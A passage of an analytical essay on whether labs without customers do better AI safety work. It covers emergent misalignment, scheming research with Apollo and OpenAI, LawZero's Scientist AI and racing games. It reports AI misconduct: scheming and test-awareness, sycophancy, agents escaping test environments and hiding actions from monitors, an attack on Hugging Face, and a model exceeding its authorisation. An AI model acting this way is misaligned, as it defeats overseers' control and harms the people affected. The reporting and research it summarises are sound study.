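This took little human work. Contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison, so the 700 comparisons in the main robot experiments took an hour at most. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, but they had to keep giving it throughout training because otherwise the system could exploit mistakes in the reward predictor.

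"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, is probably the best example of influential safety research by labs without products. But both labs had rich backers, and researchers at the time could test an important idea on Atari games. Some of the weaknesses of training AI on human feedback, the paper's method, also became clear only after developers had released chatbots trained with it. Researchers could hardly have learned from an hour of watching simulated robots that millions of people would reward a chatbot for flattering them, as they did with GPT-4o.

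### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, who worked mostly at nonprofits and universities, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, where training a model on one bad habit makes it behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

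*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 paper that reviews this research, notes that a model trained this way can still refuse a direct request for help with something harmful. The bad behaviour appears more in open-ended conversations about subjects such as power or social views, so a test made up only of harmful requests could miss it.

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so the researchers used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to businesses. They didn't need their own frontier model or data centre, but they did need OpenAI to have a product that outsiders could modify, which a lab like SSI doesn't offer. Without the weights, they couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see what had changed.

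#### What OpenAI could see inside the model

OpenAI's own researchers published a follow-up within months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same misalignment with several other kinds of bad training data. It also appeared in reasoning models trained by trial and error and in models that had never had safety training.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that seemed to represent misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly, and its strength could be used to predict whether a model would misbehave. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model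 on just a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

The outside group noticed something OpenAI had apparently missed, and OpenAI had the access to explain it.

#### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders can now use open-weight models to do much of the explaining themselves. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. According to the review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, they found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open models. They even caused it with the smallest version of LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

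These experiments are cheap. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how training data affects misalignment, each fine-tuning run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single advanced chip. At $2 an hour, a run would cost between about 70 cents and $2.50. The study tested models on 12 combinations of subject and task, so training one misaligned model for each would cost at most $30, which even a student could afford.

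A team that includes University of Bonn researchers has also examined the internals of open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those related to safety. By strengthening single features directly, the researchers made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

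They then searched a million web documents from a public collection of training text for material that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. This suggests that the form of the training examples matters as well as their subject. It doesn't settle whether removing these stories from the original training text would help. Testing that would require training models from scratch with and without them, which costs much more than fine-tuning.

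The effect also varies by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers could identify risky questions before they fine-tune a model.

Compute becomes a problem as models get larger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used models that researchers had taught to misbehave, in one case with about 20 examples. The researchers trained each model with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters five times, using different random settings, to check that the results weren't luck. They had enough compute for only one run of each 70-billion-parameter model, so the evidence is weakest for the models most like commercial ones.

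#### A joint study of scheming

Some safety research requires an outside group and a developer to work together. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't want. The two organisations trained OpenAI's models to reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. The models then behaved covertly much less often in tests, but still did so sometimes. They also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

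Apollo could design tests without customers, but training OpenAI's models required OpenAI's involvement. A developer could have designed the tests and trained the models alone, but outsiders would have had more reason to doubt its results.

### Who publishes safety research?

Universities publish more papers on AI safety than the leading companies, but other researchers cite the companies' papers far more. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used an AI model to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for particular risks.

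| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability | 795 | 383 |
| Share of their generative AI papers | 12% | 16% |
| Citations per paper, all generative AI | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

In every row except the first, the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. For example, if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

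In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The companies' lead in citations is probably even larger than recorded, because the data left out about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. OpenAI's recorded total was 17,709. But citations measure attention rather than quality, and papers about famous models tend to get a lot of attention.

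The last three rows matter most for a lab without customers. Companies have the best records of what happens when people use AI, yet only about 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems like these, compared with 6 per cent of the universities' papers. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or help someone sue them.

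Customers therefore give a company information that it may never share. This weakens the argument that selling products helps safety research in general, though a company can still use what it learns to improve its own models. The count ended in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since published studies based on real conversations, so companies may now share more.

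The study doesn't cover nonprofit safety organisations, so it can't show how much they contribute. It counts a paper from the Center for AI Safety, for example, only if an author also worked at one of the 11 institutions.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

Most of the research above tries to understand or repair the kind of AI that companies already sell. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, aims to build a different kind. Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the usual training has two basic faults. Models learn to imitate human writing, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers people like, which teaches the models to please people and perhaps to manipulate them.

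His alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate what is true, such as whether a person will lie or an action will cause a blackout, without preferring any outcome.

#### How it would work

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages.

The first stage prepares the data. If a website claims that a herb cures cancer, the system records that the website made this claim on a certain date, not that the herb cures cancer. It treats as facts only things such as direct measurements, completed calculations and proven statements. The model then has to explain why people make the claims they do. One explanation for the herb claim is that the website sells herbs.

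In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, data)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question, and *Q* is the Predictor's answer. *P* is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating general assumptions on all the data. For a hard question, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is and averages over them.

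In the third stage, ordinary computer code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely serious harm would be if the system answered and if it stayed silent. It then compares the two on a scale called log-odds:

log-odds of *p* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

excess risk = log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it stays silent

Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent if the system answers and 1 per cent if it doesn't. The excess risk is about 0.7. If the designers have set the limit at 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

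The same check could work on another company's AI agent. Before the agent deleted a file or sent a payment, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This is LawZero's most practical proposal because developers could use it without replacing their own models.

#### Why it might be safe

The safety argument depends on a condition called consequence invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after it answers. OpenAI broke this condition when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval. A company would also break it by repeatedly releasing new versions of the Predictor and selecting the ones that had the best results in use. The proof therefore rules out much of what OpenAI means by iterative deployment, at least for this part of the system.

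Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Intuitively, a system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. Suppose a plan needed 20 wrong answers, and each had a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 100 billion billion.

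A deceptive system's errors would not be independent, though, because it would make all 20 for the same reason. The argument is that nothing in the training pushes the Predictor towards having such a reason, so it could acquire one only by accident. Most of the dispute is likely to be about this assumption. Human writing contains many descriptions of people deceiving others, and a model that learns to predict what those people do might also learn to behave like them. The first stage is supposed to prevent this, but the paper only lists what that stage must achieve, without giving a finished method.

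The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate predictions, or agents that someone builds around the Predictor. The last exception is important because an honest system that can predict which plan will work could be very useful to an agent with bad aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, even suggests using Scientist AI to help build superintelligent systems more safely.

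#### Money, staff and results

LawZero started with 15 staff, and Bengio expected its first $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). On that estimate, the money would run out around December 2026. By July 2026, LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Nvidia donated computing resources that July.

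In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. It plans to open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The full amount is very large for an AI safety nonprofit, but it is less than a twentieth of what SSI has raised. It would pay for less than five days of Anthropic's research compute at the late-2026 rate.

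LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It now depends heavily on the Canadian and German governments. Ministers from both countries described the project as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty, so they want more from it than safety research. If Scientist AI turned out to be safe but not very capable, they might lose interest.

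LawZero may eventually have customers. Patriquin reports that it is developing products to sell, though it hasn't decided what they will be. The first would probably be a guardrail for existing models, perhaps in partnership with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, said staff would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

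LawZero has published more than SSI but has less to show than one might expect from its funding. Besides the proposal and the proof, LawZero lists a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and an experiment on open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the experiment, researchers either switched off part of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model read a particular sentence. The models could easily identify the sentence during which this happened, and could learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Since developers have used the first kind in training and sometimes use the second when running a model, a model might be able to detect whether it is in training. This is a useful warning for anyone who tests models, but it concerns existing AI and isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

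Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero planned to start with open-source models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. Bengio plans to prove the method at a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a much larger version. His requirement may be too strict, since spotting a dangerous action is often easier than planning one. But if he's right, LawZero will eventually need much more money for computing power, as OpenAI did in 2017.

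In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio later told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that such events had made him expect serious trouble sooner, so LawZero had moved towards goals it could reach earlier. It now wants to show that a different kind of training can produce systems that don't secretly cheat on their tasks. A lab without customers can change direction like this without breaking a contract, but other companies' progress can still put it under time pressure.

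### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's verdict on its own work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked without customers for much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000. For years its researchers studied the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, which they hoped would help people build advanced AI whose goals could be understood. In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme and kept most of the results private, partly because it worried that publishing them might help others build powerful AI.

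By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in that programme and said it had largely failed. In early 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built dangerously powerful AI.

MIRI had no customers or investors to distract it, and it still didn't solve the alignment problem. This suggests that freedom from commercial pressure isn't enough. It doesn't show that customers would have helped, since no commercial developer has solved the problem either. MIRI was also small, and much of its work came before language models were good enough to experiment on.

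MIRI's private programme is the closest precedent for SSI's secrecy. Because MIRI published so little of that work, other researchers couldn't point out mistakes early or save the useful parts when it gave up. MIRI did announce the failure, but that would be much harder for a lab whose valuation depends on investors' confidence.

LawZero also began with theory, but it has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind its proof. If one of them is wrong, LawZero could find out before spending years on the rest of the work.

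### Do findings reach deployed systems?

Commercial developers run nearly all the AI systems that people use, so most safety research makes a difference only if these developers adopt it. Their known responses to the work above vary a lot.

| Result | Who did the work | Models and compute | Known response from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind, before they sold language models | Their own | They trained chatbots with later versions |
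| Emergent misalignment | Researchers at nonprofits and universities | GPT-4o, through OpenAI's paid service | OpenAI studied the cause and found a remedy |
| Training against scheming | Apollo Research and OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI tested the method on its own models |
| Tracing misaligned features to web text | Vetter and colleagues | Four open-weight models | None reported |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Mostly theory so far | None reported |

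Developers adopted learning from human preferences because it made their products better as well as safer. A chatbot that follows instructions is much easier to sell than one that only continues text. Some of the method's inventors, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, also took it with them to Anthropic.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to study emergent misalignment, since any business using its fine-tuning service might cause it by accident. Its paper shows that outsiders can change what a developer investigates, but not that OpenAI changed a product as a result.

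Adopting Scientist AI fully would require much more of a developer. It would have to give up training by reward for results, which is how companies make agents good at their jobs. In Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading labs still prefer agents because they expect quick profits from them. A guardrail would be easier to sell to these labs, but it could also make them more willing to release dangerous agents, because they would trust it to catch mistakes. Bengio told CBS News that even safety staff at AI companies are in some ways contributing to the race, and a supplier of guardrails might deserve the same criticism.

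#### Outside evaluators

An evaluator can affect deployed systems without inventing a method that developers want to adopt. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what AI agents can do on their own. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take a human. Developers, governments and forecasters use its results to judge how fast AI is advancing.

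METR needs no customers to evaluate models, but it does need access to them. A developer decides how long evaluators get with a new model, whether they can see its reasoning, and what they may publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before METR could publish it, so readers couldn't be sure that OpenAI had changed nothing important. Evaluators may also worry that criticising a company too strongly will lose them access to its next model.

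In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support, as CityNews reports in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could help with several problems that limit outside research. They could watch a model during training and internal deployment, when outsiders usually see nothing. They might also study records of real use without the company publishing private conversations. But evaluators who can see everything and need permission to publish may improve safety inside the company while telling the public very little. If the company pays them and can dismiss them, they may become more like staff than independent critics. Evaluators should therefore have a right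 to report serious dangers to a regulator, even if the company objects.

Strauss and colleagues suggest an arrangement that wouldn't depend on each company's goodwill. Approved academics would get limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection for the data they shared. The arrangement follows banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

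Such rules would give research-only labs and universities some of the information that only developers with customers have now. Outsiders would learn less about labs like SSI, which have no usage records to share.

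## Does selling products make developers less careful?

Several researchers who left commercial developers have said the companies' priorities were weakening safety work. If selling products is the cause, a lab without customers has an advantage that could make up for some of the money, compute and feedback it lacks. But labs without products, such as Safe Superintelligence (SSI), are under the same pressure if the cause is the race to build powerful AI first.

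### How sales could weaken safety work

A launch date limits the time for testing. Business customers and marketing staff plan around it, so if training runs late, testing is the easiest stage to shorten. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that it had automated more of its tests. Automation helps with known faults, but people still need time to look for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

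Serving customers also takes up chips that safety staff could use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during research takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. At that rate, $1 billion of research compute needs another $200 million of compute for monitoring, which a company short of chips could rent to customers instead. A research-only lab that monitored the same amount of research as closely would spend as much, but it wouldn't lose revenue from customers by doing so.

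Rivals' releases can make delay expensive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that when one company cuts safety testing to release sooner, others come under pressure to do the same. But a short delay probably costs less than people assume, because existing customers keep paying for older models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If, for illustration, holding back a new model reduced that by 5 per cent, a month's delay would cost about $280 million. Anthropic could afford this once, but some customers who moved their software to a rival's model might never come back.

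### A race without customers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical game in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It uses four quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI turns out safe if the team wins.
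- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The table shows how team A fares with different choices.

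| A's safety | B's safety | Chance that A finishes first | Chance that A finishes first and safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 68% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 23.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 24.3% |

If both teams start out fully safe, A gains by cutting its safety to 0.8. B has the same reason to cut, and then A has a reason to cut again. They stop at 0.5, where neither can do better by changing its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and the general formula for it is:

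*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller

The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. Each team's chance of a safe win has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, so both would have been better off staying careful.

The danger depends heavily on the conditions. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give for four cases:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
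|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

#### Which assumptions matter

The result depends most on the assumption that cutting safety always helps a team win. If an AI needs some safety work before it is useful at all, every team will do at least that much, as a commenter argued in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the game. The game also has only one winner, and the teams choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. Real developers release many models and can change course after each one.

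Later game-theoretic models relax some of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own rate. Firms have more reason to slow down when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

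*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which a careless team may lose everything. If each team must be either always careful or always careless, both end up careless when the risk of ruin is below 51.5 per cent and careful when it is above 92.1 per cent. Between those levels, each team does best by copying the other. An agreement to be careful could hold in that range, because neither team would gain by breaking it.

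The results of these games don't depend on developers having customers. The assumption of a single winner arguably fits SSI better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which both earn billions of dollars a year though neither has beaten the other. A lab that will earn nothing until it builds superintelligence has more to lose by coming second.

Products could still change the conditions of the race. Competition for customers may increase enmity, but a company that can profit in second place has less reason to gamble. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 game to a proposal that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful. Products may also affect patience. A company with quarterly sales targets may care less about the distant future than a well-funded lab without products does, though a lab that is running out of money is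 probably the least patient.

### The compute promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on controlling superintelligence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never came close to getting this, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

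OpenAI's promise of a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 was vague. It could have meant a fifth of that compute every year, or a single fifth spread over four years, which averages 5 per cent a year. Because the promise didn't cover compute secured later, it became easier to keep as the company grew. OpenAI could therefore have kept at least the weaker version without giving up much.

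Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, which made its research harder and harder. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team that month and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Leike saw the decisions from inside OpenAI, so his statement is the best direct evidence that products harmed safety work. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about a quarter of its compute for customers in 2024 and the rest for research and training. Much of the compute his team didn't get may therefore have gone to building more capable models. A developer that builds models without selling them also has to divide its compute between capability and safety.

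### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause model development if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

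A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone and less careful companies carried on, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would lose its influence. But developers are most likely to want an exception when competition is close, which is also when a pledge is most useful. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* discusses a critic's broader charge that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly weakened several safety commitments.

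The change shows that a developer with a strong reputation for safety will loosen its rules under competition. It provides little evidence about the effect of having customers. SSI could reason the same way about a rival close to superintelligence, and outsiders would not know because SSI has never published such a policy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had been there for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Giving up the shares makes it more likely that he meant what he said.

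His complaint was mainly about racing. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he also told the Wall Street Journal that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. That claim would apply to a research-only lab too.

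Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, but he didn't say how much each contributes.

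A few resignations can't show what most staff think, since satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. But Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter to ask for tools to slow automated AI development, so many current employees also worry about speed.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026 after their models broke out of test environments.

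| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of this kind | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
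| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It shelved the release |

These decisions count against the claim that commercial developers always put products first. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also moved safety work into its more secure environments before other work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that independent experts estimated the compute cost of investigating the July attack on Hugging Face at $4 million to $15 million. Even $15 million is only about five hours of OpenAI's revenue that spring, so the delays probably mattered much more to the company than the cost of the investigation.

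The August pause was limited, however. Fortune reports that OpenAI kept working on products for customers. Ten days after announcing that its largest run was on hold, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. By then it was also close to releasing Astra. OpenAI may have had good reason to keep its existing products going, since the trouble had started in research, but a pause that doesn't interrupt sales is a weak test of whether a company will put safety before revenue.

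OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

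Outsiders have little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier in the year by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

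The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI meant to sell the model. In internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Customers don't want such an agent in their systems either, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. The decision also seems to have caused little delay, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has already appeared on Gray Swan's public safety tracker.

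All of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that commercial developers will stop for a few weeks when they have clear evidence of a problem, but none has yet given up months of sales because of a danger it only suspected.

### Pressure from the stock market

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 is another sign of restraint, though he also had ordinary business reasons to wait. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Go Public In November With $2 Trillion Valuation In Sight* reports him saying that a listing would be more realistic once OpenAI had run "a few safety cases", which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. But Nolan had already reported on 9 September that OpenAI's timetable was slipping towards 2027. The market was also poor for most new listings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving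 holiday* (2026) reports that the year's new stocks, excluding the two largest, had lost 4 per cent on average.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, and its shares opened about 34 per cent above the offer price. In a message that day, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He did not specify when Anthropic would stop. Its earlier pledge to pause was more specific, but it lasted less than three years.

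Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't force Amodei to hurry. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But staff are a source of pressure. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely, so many employees would lose money if a long delay to a model lowered the share price in the meantime.

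Anthropic's contracts may matter more than its shareholders. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a related share sale brought in about $105 billion more. Together, that is more than three times the $69.8 billion it has to pay under its commitments in the next 12 months, so a pause of several months shouldn't threaten the company. But it needs continued sales or further investment to pay for most of its $895 billion of commitments. SSI has no known obligations on this scale, so it could stop for a year much more easily.

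Listing on a stock exchange forces a company to tell outsiders more. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that developing highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Files S-1 For IPO Ahead of Proposed November Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, but a private lab with no customers doesn't have to publish any.

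### What commercial developers reply

Commercial developers argue that customers reward safety. In Forbes India's *Anthropic Claude*, Anthropic's chief technology officer links the company's safety work to an assistant that admits when it doesn't know something. More than 1,900 customers each generated at least $1 million in revenue for Anthropic over a year, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. A bank or hospital paying that much can demand evidence that a model is reliable, and leave if it isn't.

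*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a game that shows when this works. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but people may find out that a developer was careless and stop using its products. Suppose a careless developer works twice as fast as a careful one. It gets two-thirds of the market, against half if both are careful. If *p* is the chance of exposure, and leaving aside the cost of safety work and any prize for finishing the race, carelessness stops paying when:

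⅔ × (1 − *p*) < ½

This is true when *p* is more than 25 per cent. Customers can therefore discipline a developer over faults they are likely to notice, such as invented facts or deleted files. They may not notice a model that hides its aims, and they sometimes reward a fault, as users did when they approved of GPT-4o's flattery. A research-only lab has no customers to lose, so it lacks even this partial check.

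Anthropic also argues that a safer company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first scaling policy, and Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. But companies copy weaker standards too, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

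A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* that these researchers sped up AI development and gave flawed safety reasons for it. The critic admits the post isn't balanced. Settling whether they sped it up would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

Another problem with this reply is that, in the racing game, a lab that thinks no rival would be as responsible has an enmity close to 1, and so has the strongest reason to take risks to win. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe this. Founders of a research-only lab who believe that only they can build safe superintelligence are in the same position.

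### How to separate products from racing

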